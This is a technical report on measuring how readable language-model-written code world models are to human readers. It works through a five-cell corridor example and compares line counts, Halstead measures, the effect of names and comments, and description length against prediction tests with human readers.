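# Measuring the readability of machine-written world-model programs

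## What a code world model is and what it means to read one

A world model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state and often a reward. Planning systems use world models to try out actions in simulation before taking them in the real environment, where an action may take time or be irreversible. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the best-known world models are neural networks, and a person can learn almost nothing about what a network will predict by looking at its weights.

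A code world model is a world model that a language model writes as an ordinary program, usually in Python. Its transition function maps a state and an action to the next state. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as the author and the code as the world model. Once written, the program runs without further calls to the language model. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its name. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) arrived at it independently at about the same time in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*.

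The name has since taken on other meanings. FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, uses it for a language model it trained on records of running Python programs. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent keeps the rules of a visual world in code while a video model draws the pictures. Neither is a code world model in Dainese and colleagues' sense, in which the program itself makes the prediction.

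### The corridor example

One example small enough to check by hand is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. A key lies in cell 1 and a locked door fills cell 3. A walker starts in cell 2 without the key and moves one cell left or right at a time. The walker picks up the key on entering cell 1 and keeps it from then on. The walker cannot enter cell 3 from either side without the key, and can never walk off the ends of the corridor. A blocked move leaves the walker in place. The state is therefore a pair consisting of the walker's cell and whether the walker has the key.

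The rule version of the program follows this description closely:

```python
MOVE = {"L": -1, "R": 1}
def step(x, key, action):
    new_x = x + MOVE[action]
    if new_x not in range(5) or (new_x == 3 and not key):
        new_x = x
    return new_x, key or new_x == 1
```

The table version lists every transition that can occur and looks up the answer:

```python
TABLE = {
    (2, False, "L"): (1, True),
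    (2, False, "R"): (2, False),
    (0, True, "L"): (0, True),
    (0, True, "R"): (1, True),
    (1, True, "L"): (0, True),
    (1, True, "R"): (2, True),
    (2, True, "L"): (1, True),
    (2, True, "R"): (3, True),
    (3, True, "L"): (2, True),
    (3, True, "R"): (4, True),
    (4, True, "L"): (3, True),
    (4, True, "R"): (4, True),
}
def step(x, key, action):
    return TABLE[x, key, action]
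```

The arithmetic version codes left as 0 and right as 1, and "no key" and "key" likewise as 0 and 1. It computes the answer with hardly a visible condition:

```python
def f(p, q, r):
    s = min(4, max(0, p + 2*r - 1))
    s -= (s == 3) * (1 - q)
    return s, q | (s == 1)
```

The walker can be in only six states: in cell 2 without the key, or in any of the five cells with it. Each state allows two actions, so the table has twelve transitions. The other two programs give the same answers, as a trace of their intermediate values shows. In the middle columns, the number before the arrow is the first value of `new_x` or `s`, and the number after it is the value the program returns.

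| Cell, key, action | `new_x` in the rule version | `s` in the arithmetic version | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no, left | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1, yes |
| 2, no, right | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 2, no |
| 0, yes, left | −1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0, yes |
| 0, yes, right | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1, yes |
| 1, yes, left | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0, yes |
| 1, yes, right | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2, yes |
| 2, yes, left | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1, yes |
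| 2, yes, right | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3, yes |
| 3, yes, left | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2, yes |
| 3, yes, right | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4, yes |
| 4, yes, left | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3, yes |
| 4, yes, right | 5 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4, yes |

Five cells, two key values and two actions make twenty possible combinations, eight of which are not in the table. For those eight, the table version stops with an error. The rule version and the arithmetic version agree on seven of them and differ on the eighth, where the walker is in cell 4 without the key and moves left. Both first compute cell 3. The rule version then puts the walker back in cell 4, where it was. The arithmetic version subtracts one and returns cell 2, so the walker passes through a locked door. Subtracting one puts the walker back where it was only if it came from the left, which is always the case in actual play for a walker without the key. The mistake would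 appear if someone reused the program for a corridor in which the walker starts at the far end.

### How a language model writes the program

Suppose the first draft of the rule version omits the door, so its condition reads only `if new_x not in range(5)`. When the walker steps right from cell 2, the draft predicts cell 3, but the environment returns cell 2. A checking script replays the recorded step, finds the mismatch and passes it to the language model, which adds the missing clause. All the systems below use this cycle of draft, replay and repair, but they differ in where the records come from and how often the check runs.

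Tang and colleagues let an agent act for at least ten actions and store each step with its state, action, reward and next state. They prompt GPT-4 with a random sample of these steps and ask for a program. The program has to reproduce every stored step, so for each recorded state $s$ and action $a$ with next state $s'$, the transition function $\hat{T}$ must satisfy $\hat{T}(s,a)=s'$, and the reward must match too. If the program fails, they send it back to GPT-4 with steps it did not reproduce. They also require what they call optimism, which means that some sequence of actions must lead to a reward inside the program, so that the agent always has a plan worth trying.

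They recommend this way of working for targets with many corner cases, because the program can grow one failed test at a time, and they report programs of more than 250 lines. This is a sensible way to reach a correct program, but the result may be hard for a person to follow, since patching each failure can add many special cases where one general rule would do.

Dainese and colleagues start from a written description of the environment and a fixed set of records, which for most of their 18 environments comes from ten episodes. The program must offer a function `step()` that returns the next state, the reward and a signal that the episode has ended. They search over a tree of candidate programs. At each node the language model may generate new code, improve code that predicted a step wrongly, or fix code that crashed. The search favours programs with high accuracy, defined over the $N$ recorded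 steps as

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}'_i = s'_i] + \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat{r}_i = r_i] + \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_i = d_i]\right)$$

where $s'$, $r$ and $d$ are the recorded next state, reward and end signal, the hats mark the program's predictions, and $\mathbf{1}$ is one for a match and zero otherwise. Two things about this number matter to anyone who meets it in a paper. A program that never gets the next state right can still score two thirds. And the number comes from the very steps that guided the search, so it is not held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on transitions that played no part in the writing.

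Much of the work in 2026 has gone into ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March as a benchmark of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The main score, relative human action efficiency, combines how many levels a system completes with how many moves it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent maintains a program with two parts. One turns the picture into objects and attributes, and the other holds the transition rules. The program passes the check only if it reproduces the whole history of the game, and the agent receives the predicted and observed outcomes for every mismatch. In one game, the program had no rule for a device that changes colours, so it predicted that a key would stay orange when it actually turned blue. The check covers the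 whole history because a revision can improve predictions on the current level while making the program less accurate overall. This happened in another game with the check switched off, where agreement with the full record fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. *OPINE-World* (2026) also repairs its program whenever a stored observation contradicts it.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, adds a step in which a controller repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules and remove ad hoc exceptions. This is meant to improve prediction, on the idea that a simpler program that fits the same record is more likely to hold in new levels. That the simplified programs are also easier for people to read is a plausible guess at most.

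These agents do not always need a program. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with prose notes, the score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9 to 58.8 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Rodionov's second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), had more mixed results. With GPT-5.5, an agent that kept only a textual description beat one that had to maintain a program without further checks, at both levels of reasoning effort. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent finished every public level in 41 percent fewer moves than the human baseline, but the variant with a checked program still scored higher. Performance alone may therefore not justify using a program, and if the justification is that people can read it, that claim needs separate evidence.

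As Rodionov points out, passing a replay check shows that a program agrees with the observed transitions, but not what it does elsewhere. The three corridor versions agree on everything that can happen in the corridor, so no record of play can distinguish them. Replay therefore cannot show whether one version is easier to read than another.

### The claim that people can read it

Tang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that code allows people to audit a system's knowledge "because programming languages are designed to be human-interpretable". They also called their program for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, human-understandable. Dainese and colleagues list interpretability among the advantages of code. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) refers to an "explicit, human-readable program", and the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) states that neural networks can only approximate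 the interpretability of world models in code.

Other papers claim less. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) call the programs in *Tycho*, another ARC-AGI-3 system, inspectable and editable. Rodionov writes that one can inspect, edit and run such a program, and Li and colleagues write that one can inspect, replay and verify it. These descriptions are accurate, but they also fit the four-line arithmetic version, which anyone can open, run and change. They describe access to the program's text, which is a real gain over a neural network but does not show what a person learns from reading it.

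The argument from programming language design has a similar gap. Python is designed for people, but the arithmetic version is also correct Python. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers declared their models interpretable as if it were an axiom, without saying what they meant. He had linear models and decision trees in mind, but the complaint applies equally to code world models, especially since studies with human readers are scarce.

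The claim would matter a good deal for oversight if it held. Several proposals for safe AI use a world model to calculate safety quantities, such as whether an action can be undone, which states remain within reach, and how much influence a person keeps over what happens. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, point out that an error in the world model becomes an error in the safety quantity, which even a faultless planner cannot correct. They had five language models turn written descriptions into formal games, and had their own reference models for nine of the games. Of 135 generated models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

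The figure of 28 is not a count of the acceptable models, because the comparison penalises legitimate differences in how finely a model divides up its states and looks only three moves deep. Some of the errors are clear, though. For one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the instructions had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. The invented bids changed which strategies exist in the game, but the mechanical checks did not catch them. A person who could tell from the program what it would predict would have had a fair chance of noticing them. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how far such errors distort the safety quantities; the argument is based on how people calculate those quantities.

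Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, define a "readable world model" with coding agents as the readers. It is an accessible and interpretable representation of an environment's mechanisms that these agents can examine and reason over. Their example is the environment's own source code, which they gave to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. They had Codex write programs that choose actions, and these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks with far less experience of the environment.

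This tests reading by its results, which is more informative than just calling code readable, but it gives little evidence about how well people can read the code. A coding agent can read a long file in moments and test its conclusions in the environment, while a person with a printed page and ten minutes can do neither. An environment's source code is also accurate by definition, but a program that a language model wrote from records may be wrong about parts of the environment that nobody has visited.

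### Four properties behind the word "readable"

People who call a program readable may mean that it looks pleasant, that they understand it, that they can work out its output, or that it describes the environment correctly. The corridor programs show that a program can be readable in one of these senses but not in another.

Appearance means layout, names and comments. The table version is the tidiest of the three because its entries are in rows. Renaming `p`, `q` and `r` to `x`, `key` and `action` would make the arithmetic version look clearer and would probably help a little, but the reader would still have to work out that the program locks a door by multiplying by `(1 - q)`.

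Understanding means knowing why the program answers as it does. Lipton's related notion of decomposability requires every part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. Someone who understands the rule version can say that the door stays shut for a walker without the key. A reader of the table version can predict perfectly without understanding, by finding the right row and copying out the answer, and may never realise that the corridor contains a door. Conversely, a reader may explain well what a long program is for and still get a particular case wrong.

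Simulatability is Lipton's term for the strictest kind of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For a code world model, this means working out the next state by hand, without running the program. Lipton notes that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. In a decision tree, the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, so a huge tree may need only a few steps per prediction.

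The table version of the corridor behaves like such a tree. It is the longest of the three versions, but each prediction takes only one lookup. The arithmetic version is the shortest, but the reader has to do several small calculations for each prediction. A measure of size and a measure of effort will therefore rank the two in opposite orders, and only tests with readers can show which order is right. In a 250-line program, length also adds effort, because a reader who needs only ten of the lines has to find them first.

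Lipton calls "reasonable time" subjective, but adds that the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. He therefore concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, because an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. By the same reasoning, a world model is not necessarily readable just because it is written as code.

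A program's readability is independent of how accurately it predicts the environment. The draft without a door is slightly simpler than the finished rule version, and a reader will predict its output at least as easily. It is right on eleven of the twelve transitions that can occur, but wrong on the locked door, which is the only reason to fetch the key. The arithmetic version is right on all twelve but harder to follow. Held-out accuracy therefore cannot replace a test of readers.

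A world model can reproduce recorded transitions more accurately without being more useful to an agent. Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of using a world model on ARC-AGI-3. Automatic repair after every failed check produced programs that reproduced the observed transitions much more accurately, but agents with those programs scored 83.07, while agents that requested a model only when they chose to scored 88.49.

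The rest of this report judges a program's readability by how well readers can predict its output. A prediction test measures this directly. People read the program, receive a state and an action, and say what the program will return. How the program looks and how well readers understand it matter only to the extent that they help readers make these predictions. A proxy is any measure computed without human readers, such as a line count, and it is useful to the extent that it agrees with the readers' results.

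The right answer in such a test is whatever the program returns, even when the program is wrong about the world. For example, a reader of the arithmetic version might be given "cell 4, no key, move left" and answer that the walker stays in cell 4 because the door is locked. That is correct about the corridor, but it is scored as wrong because the program returns cell 2. An overseer needs to predict "cell 2", because only someone who anticipates that output can object to it.

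## Choosing which code to count and measuring its length

The table version of the corridor program has 16 source lines (lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments). Moving its twelve entries into a data file leaves three lines, one to load the file and two for the function. The program still makes the same predictions, and a reader still needs all twelve entries to work out where the walker will end up. Length is the easiest proxy for readability to measure, but a line count is hard to interpret unless it is reported with what was counted.

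The prediction test settles most of these choices. Readers must predict the next state from a state and an action, so the count should include the text they need to do that. Any other text should be counted separately or left out.

### Which parts of the program to count

Researchers apply the idea of a world model in code to very different programs. The survey by Li and colleagues includes state machines, complete simulators and code that draws web pages, so line counts from two papers may measure different kinds of program.

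The count should always include the transition function, and it should include the reward and the end-of-episode signal if readers have to predict them. Asking readers to predict the reward is useful because a planner chooses actions to increase it, so an overseer who cannot anticipate the reward will probably not anticipate the plan. Separate figures for each part are better than one total, because a program can have a simple reward rule and a complicated movement rule.

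Some programs also contain code that turns a picture into objects, as in Zeng and colleagues' *Schema*. The argument for counting this code is that a mistake in it affects every later prediction. Readers need it if the test shows them a picture, but not if the test gives them a list of objects. Similarly, they need the renderer, the code that turns the predicted state back into a picture, only if the test asks them to predict a picture. In *Code World Model*, a learned video model does the rendering, so there is no rendering code to count, and readers can't work out the final image from the program.

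The planner is usually a separate program. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), for instance, a language model writes the rules of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four as code, and a standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out moves in that code. The length of the search program has nothing to do with the rules of either game. The search program belongs in the count only if readers have to predict what the agent will do, which is harder than predicting the world model's output.

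A world model may also be only partly code. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models simulated businesses such as a coffee shop. A language model writes functions for the direct effects of actions, for changes that happen whatever the agent does (such as paying fixed salaries), and for checks on whether an action is allowed. Neural networks predict the uncertain quantities, including the budget, which is also the reward. A graph records which of these quantities depend on which others, for example that customer satisfaction affects the number of customers on the same day. But even a reader who knew all the code could not predict how much money the shop will have tomorrow. A line count for such a system should come with a list of the quantities that the code does not predict.

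The safest rule for helper functions is to count every function that the transition function calls, directly or through other functions. Otherwise, an author could shorten `step()` by moving the test for the locked door into a function called `blocked()`, even though the reader would still have to read that test unless the name alone made it clear. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this rule, because participants in the study who could not explain a helper function often could not explain the functions that called it either.

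Libraries can hide much of a program's code. Nazari and colleagues worked with programs from DreamCoder, a system that searches for programs matching given examples of inputs and outputs. One of these programs sorts a list of numbers in 18 lines. Two of its three top-level functions come from a library that DreamCoder built from earlier tasks, and without them the program has four lines. Python's built-in `sorted` does the same job in one call. These three figures measure different things, though few people would want to add Python's own source code to the count. A reasonable compromise is to leave out well-known public libraries but list the functions the program uses from them, and to count any library the system wrote for itself, since no reader will have seen it before.

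Facts about a particular level raise a similar problem. The rule version contains the corridor's length, the door's position and the key's position as the numbers 5, 3 and 1. Moving them into a level file would let the same function handle other corridors. *Position Paper* (Juliano, 2019), an early proposal for machine learning systems that produce source code, recommended keeping large amounts of data outside the program. This is sensible engineering, but it also makes the program look shorter. Counting the level facts is reasonable because readers need them to make predictions. However, readers can look them up for each level, whereas they have to learn the rules only once. It therefore makes sense to report the length of the rules and the level facts separately, unless the data file contains the behaviour itself. This exception applies to the table version, because its twelve entries are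 the transition function even if they are stored in a separate file.

### Comments, dead code and layout

Source lines exclude comments by definition. Counting comments would reflect the time people spend reading them, but it would also make a program look less readable when someone adds a helpful one. Counting docstrings, the descriptions in quotation marks at the top of Python functions, has the same drawback. Python treats docstrings as ordinary text values, so a count of tokens or tree nodes includes them unless someone removes them first. Some agents also keep separate prose notes alongside their program, which can hold the same information. A study can report the number of words in comments, docstrings and notes next to the code count, and state which of them the test readers received.

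That statement matters because published code is often not what the language model wrote. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) removed comments by hand from the programs they printed, to make them more readable. One of those programs also contains dead code, which can never affect the output. It defines a function called `update_opponent_patterns` that is never called, and an unnamed function a few lines further down does the same work. Readers have to work out that dead code is irrelevant, which is a reason to report the length of the file as they will see it, along with a second figure after cleaning. Code that no recorded step has reached is not dead, because it determines what the program predicts in states that nobody has visited, and those are the predictions it is most important for an overseer not to miss.

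Layout is the easiest thing to standardise. Writing the whole table on one line would reduce the table version from 16 lines to three without changing any symbols. Running every program through the same automatic formatter before counting prevents this, as long as settings such as the maximum line length are also the same.

### Lines, tokens, tree nodes and Halstead's measures

A token is the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, a number, a keyword or a symbol. The expression `s == 3` has three tokens. Token counts exclude line breaks, so they are less sensitive to layout than line counts.

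A syntax tree represents a program's structure. In the tree for `s == 3`, a node for the comparison has the name `s` and the constant 3 beneath it. The tree omits brackets used only for grouping, because its shape already shows the grouping. Python's parser also creates nodes for operators and for whether a name is being read or written, so anyone reporting a node count needs to say which nodes it includes. The counts below include only statements, expressions and function parameters.

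Maurice Halstead, a computer scientist, proposed a family of measures in the 1970s that divide a program into operators and operands. Operands are roughly the things a program works on, such as names and constants, and operators are what it does with them. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the numbers of different operators and operands, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the total numbers of times they occur. Then

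$$V = (N_1+N_2)\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2), \qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}, \qquad E = D\,V.$$

Volume $V$ measures a program's size and grows with both its length and the variety of its vocabulary. Difficulty $D$ rises when a program uses many different operators or often repeats the same operands. Effort $E$ is the product of volume and difficulty, and Halstead meant it to reflect the work of writing or understanding the program.

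The formulas do not define what counts as an operator. Here, every name and constant is an operand, and every keyword and symbol is an operator. A pair of brackets counts as one operator, and so does `not in`. The rule version has 28 operators, 16 of them different, and 25 operands, 12 of them different. Its volume is $53 \times \log_2 28 \approx 255$, its difficulty is $8 \times 25/12 \approx 16.7$, and its effort is about 4,246. The arithmetic version has 24 operators and 22 operands, with 12 different ones of each. Its volume is $46 \times \log_2 24 \approx 211$, its difficulty is 11, and its effort is about 2,320.

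| Measure | Rule version | Table version | Arithmetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Tokens | 59 | 191 | 52 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 43 | 98 | 36 |
| Halstead volume | 255 | 731 | 211 |
| Halstead difficulty | 16.7 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Halstead effort | 4,246 | 14,418 | 2,320 |

In every row, the arithmetic version scores as the simplest and the table version as the most complex. That order is doubtful for a person making predictions, because the table version needs only one lookup per answer and the arithmetic version needs several calculations. Someone who has read the rule version can remember that the door stays shut without the key and answer several questions without rereading the code. Only a test could show how most readers do, but the arithmetic version's 45 percent lower effort score is poor evidence that it is easier than the rule version.

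The low score comes from how the difficulty formula treats operators. The rule version has more distinct operators, partly because it uses `if`, `or`, `and` and `not`, the words that make it read like a sentence. The formula adds difficulty for each one. The arithmetic version does the same work with plus, minus and times instead.

The scores also depend heavily on the counting rule. A narrower rule counts only arithmetic, comparison and logical symbols as operators and each of their arguments as an operand, with `-=` counted as a minus. Under this rule, the volumes become 106 for the rule version and 113 for the arithmetic version, which reverses their order. Effort falls to 496 and 390, respectively. *code_transformed* (2025), a study of how language models influence code, probably used a similarly narrow rule, because Python programs by Anthropic's Claude averaged only about six different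 operators. It converted effort into seconds by dividing by 18, which gave an average of 128 seconds. By that conversion, the rule version of the corridor would take 236 seconds under the broad counting rule and 28 under the narrow one. Halstead figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same counting rule, and preferably the same software.

Effort is the product of volume and difficulty. Both tend to grow with program size, so effort grows faster than either, and a few large programs can dominate the mean. For the Python programs by Claude in *code_transformed*, the mean effort was 2,304 and the standard deviation was 2,061. Listing the values for individual programs is more informative than reporting the mean.

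Length also depends on which language model wrote the program. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build complete software projects from scratch, found that successful and unsuccessful projects by the same model were mixed across the whole range of sizes. Claude models produced very large projects more often than GPT models did. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote projects of similar size even though one solved far more tasks than the other. *E2E-SWE* concluded that line counts reflect a model's coding style more than its correctness. The projects were much larger than most code world models, but the same problem would arise when comparing two world-model systems that use different language models. One system's programs might be shorter because its language model writes terser code, not because its method is better at finding general rules.

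### Choosing the simplest program that fits

Wang and colleagues included a Halstead measure in their search for Python programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. They wanted to know how people and language models differ when they play repeatedly against the same opponent. They used data from 411 people, who played 300-round games against computer opponents, and had four language models play under matching conditions. They then searched for a program for each kind of player.

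These programs closely resemble code world models, but they predict a player's behaviour rather than an environment's. Each one takes the last two moves, the reward and a stored internal state, and returns an updated state and a score for each possible next move. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly changes programs to improve their scores. Every program had up to ten adjustable numbers, which an optimisation procedure fitted to the data.

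Wang and colleagues scored each program on likelihood and simplicity. Likelihood measures how much probability the program assigned to the moves that players made. Simplicity was defined as negative Halstead effort. The number of adjustable parameters, which statisticians often use to measure simplicity, could not distinguish the programs because Wang and colleagues treated it as the same for all of them.

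The search produced a Pareto frontier, meaning the set of programs for which no other program is better on one score without being worse on the other. From it the researchers picked what they call the simplest-but-best program:

$$\mathrm{SBB}(\epsilon) \in \arg\max_{\phi \in PF}\left\{\, s(\phi) \;:\; \ell(\phi) > \max_{\phi'} \ell(\phi') - \epsilon \,\right\}$$

Here $PF$ is the frontier, $s$ is simplicity and $\ell$ is the likelihood on games set aside for evaluation. They chose the program with the lowest Halstead effort among those on the frontier whose likelihood was within $\epsilon$ of the best. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.005. For comparison, random guessing gives a likelihood of one third, and the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.491. This is a sensible way to avoid adding a lot of code for a tiny gain in accuracy. However, the choice uses the evaluation games, so the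 chosen program's score on them is not a fully independent test.

The researchers read the chosen programs and compared their mechanisms. The program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also used the opponent's previous move, and the program for GPT-5.1 used the previous two. This is evidence that experts can extract a meaningful difference from such code. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the ideas in many programs along the frontier, to check that the chosen ones were not unusual.

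The paper reports no test with human readers. The instructions to the language model said that programs would be scored on how understandable they were "to a fellow scientist", but this was measured by Halstead effort. The paper also states that optimising for Halstead effort made the programs more interpretable, but its only measure of interpretability is the Halstead score itself.

The program chosen for people shows why a test would be useful. It has about 55 lines and an internal state of 33 numbers. One line uses the function `einsum` to multiply and add up 27 stored values with three sets of weights, yet it adds little more to a Halstead count than an ordinary function call. A reader can say in general terms that the program learns from rewards and tends to repeat its last move, but would need a calculator and a long time to work out the next state by hand. A search that rewards low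 Halstead effort also rewards compressing calculations into library calls like this one. It is unclear whether this influenced the programs in the study, but anyone who uses such a score as a target should check for it.

### Evidence on length from human readers

Short programs can be hard for people to predict. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science students short functions in Python or JavaScript and asked for the exact output on a given input. The students had paper and pencil but could not run the code. All 20 original functions had fewer than 15 lines, but only 40.5 percent of the students' answers on these versions were right.

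One of the functions calculates a sequence in which each term is the sum of the three before it. The students were given the input 14, for which the correct answer is 927. One of the twelve answers from students who saw the function with either its original names or misleading ones was correct. Most of the others were guesses such as 12, 15 or a small Fibonacci number. A line count measures the length of the function, which is short, but not the length of the calculation, which is long.

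The study offers little help in setting a maximum length for a readable program because its functions were all short by design. By contrast, Tang and colleagues report world models of more than 250 lines, and *OPINE-World* gives line counts that are discussed in the section on branching. Accuracy fell to 34.1 percent among some students who saw versions in which software had split the code into blocks and added steps to control their order. These versions were longer but also more convoluted, so the drop cannot be attributed to length. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of rules in a world model while keeping the work needed for each prediction constant, or do the reverse.

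### What names and comments do for readers

Renaming every variable in a program does not change its line, token or tree-node counts or its Halstead scores, as long as different things keep different names, so these measures cannot distinguish `stickiness_bias` from `b4`. Juliano expected the first programs from his proposed systems to be full of meaningless identifiers, and warned that legible code is not the same as terse code. He added that good names are only part of the problem, because readers also rely on familiar ways of organising a program.

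Nazari and colleagues tested the effect of names on machine-written code. DreamCoder gives its functions names such as `g1` and `g2`, and a language model given only the code often suggests bad replacements. Their system, NomNom, first runs the program and records what each function receives and returns. It then gives these examples to a language model, which proposes a name. A second language model writes a new function from only the name and the types of input and output. If the whole program still satisfies its original examples with the new function in place, the system accepts the name. Otherwise it tries again, up to 20 times. The proposed names matched those chosen by the researchers 79 percent of the time with NomNom, compared with 24 percent when the model was given only the code.

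They then ran two studies with 18 student programmers each. In the first, every participant read four programs, two with names from the simple method and two with names from NomNom. Participants explained what each function did, then explained step by step how the program would run on a specific input. The researchers scored the answers between 0 and 1. The overall comprehension score was 18 percent with the simple method's names and 76 percent with NomNom's.

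In the second study, participants saw examples of each function's inputs and outputs and rated suggested names on a five-point scale from inappropriate to appropriate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.11 for the simple method and 0.89 for NomNom. Most participants only checked whether the name fitted the examples, so the ratings measure whether the names were accurate, not whether they helped anyone follow the code.

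The difference between 18 and 76 percent overstates what good names add. None of the simple method's names for the 12 functions in the first study were suitable; four made no sense and eight were misleading. The study therefore compared good names with bad ones, and had no group that saw neutral names such as `g1`. Some participants noticed that a name did not match the code and trusted the name anyway.

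The questions are also a problem, because a participant who sees a function called `getFirstNItems` can explain what it does by repeating the name. The walkthrough was closer to a prediction test, but the researchers scored whether participants correctly described how the functions used one another, not whether they arrived at the right output. Some participants who could not follow the code guessed these relationships from the names.

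In a later study, Nguyen and colleagues did ask for outputs, and they found a much smaller effect. Accuracy was 40.5 percent with the original variable names, 38.7 percent with uninformative ones and 38.0 percent with misleading ones. Each condition had about 120 answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is roughly 12 points if the answers are treated as independent. The results are compatible with no effect on accuracy or with a fairly substantial one. The researchers had also replaced every function name in the original versions with `myFunct`, so they did not test the kind of name that Nazari and colleagues had studied.

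Names did affect speed. Students took 140 seconds on average with the original code and about a minute longer with any altered version, including those with only the names changed. In a prediction test with a strict time limit, this delay could cause a difference in accuracy, which is one reason to record both time and accuracy.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, grouped the same answers by level of experience. Misleading names reduced accuracy from 34.2 to 26.3 percent among beginners and from 45.1 to 37.5 percent among intermediate programmers, but accuracy rose with misleading names from 40.5 to 55.6 percent among the most experienced students. They took this as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on code structure. They may be right, but the 55.6 percent figure seems to come from fewer than 30 answers, since it matches 15 correct out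 of 27. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also cautions that experts' attention to how code works does not mean they reason independently of names.

Names may matter more for explaining a program than for working out its output. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives an example in which a language model described the purpose of a piece of code with its original names, but could only narrate it line by line after the researchers removed the names and changed nothing else. A person might also miss the purpose without the names, yet still trace the program correctly. If so, good names could make people feel that they understand a world model without making their predictions much more accurate. Good names may likewise raise ratings of how readable code looks, which a later section covers.

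There is less evidence on comments. Nazari and colleagues chose names over comments partly because a second language model can test a name by writing code from it, and they left checking free-form comments to future work. A comment doesn't affect what the program returns, so it can be wrong without causing an error.

The same is true of names, and replaying recorded transitions cannot detect a misleading one. In the program that Wang and colleagues found for human players, `opponent_choice_history` sounds like a list of past moves, but it contains three numbers that summarise them. NomNom's check could be adapted to code world models by having a language model rewrite a helper function from its name, putting the new version into the program and replaying the recorded transitions. This would not catch everything. In one of Nazari and colleagues' examples, a rewritten function for finding the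 largest number in a list failed on lists of negative numbers but passed the check because no example contained negative numbers.

A study can test how much names and comments contribute by giving one group of readers the program as the language model wrote it, a second group the same program with neutral names, and a third the program without comments. All three versions have the same number of source lines, so a line count would not reflect any reliable difference in the readers' predictions.

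## Measuring description length

Line and token counts weight every unit equally, even though a reader can guess some parts of a program in advance and has to study others. Description length, which is meant to account for this difference, is the number of bits needed to write down a program plus the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, favours the explanation of the data with the smallest total. Some researchers use it, formally or loosely, to get general rules out of a language model instead of long lists of special cases. The shorter program may not be the one people can predict.

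### The two-part code

If $H$ is the program and $D$ is the record of observed transitions, the total is

$$L(H, D) = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The corridor draft that omits the door shows how the two terms trade off. Halstead volume can serve as a rough value for $L(H)$, because it is the number of bits in the program's text when every distinct symbol has a code of the same length. It leaves out the bits needed to list the symbols. The draft has a volume of 209 bits and the finished rule version has 255, so the clause about the door adds 46 bits.

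For $L(D \mid H)$, suppose that whoever decodes the message already has the states and actions and lacks only the next states. The finished version needs no corrections. The draft gets one of the twelve transitions wrong, so a correction has to name the failed step and say which of the six possible states really followed. If the record contains every transition $k$ times, the corrections cost

$$\log_2\binom{12k}{k} + k\log_2 6 \text{ bits}$$

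For $k = 1$ the corrections take about 6 bits, so the draft has the smaller total by 40 bits. The draft's total is still smaller at $k = 6$, where the corrections take 43 bits. Adding the door reduces the total only once $k$ reaches 7 and the corrections take 50 bits.

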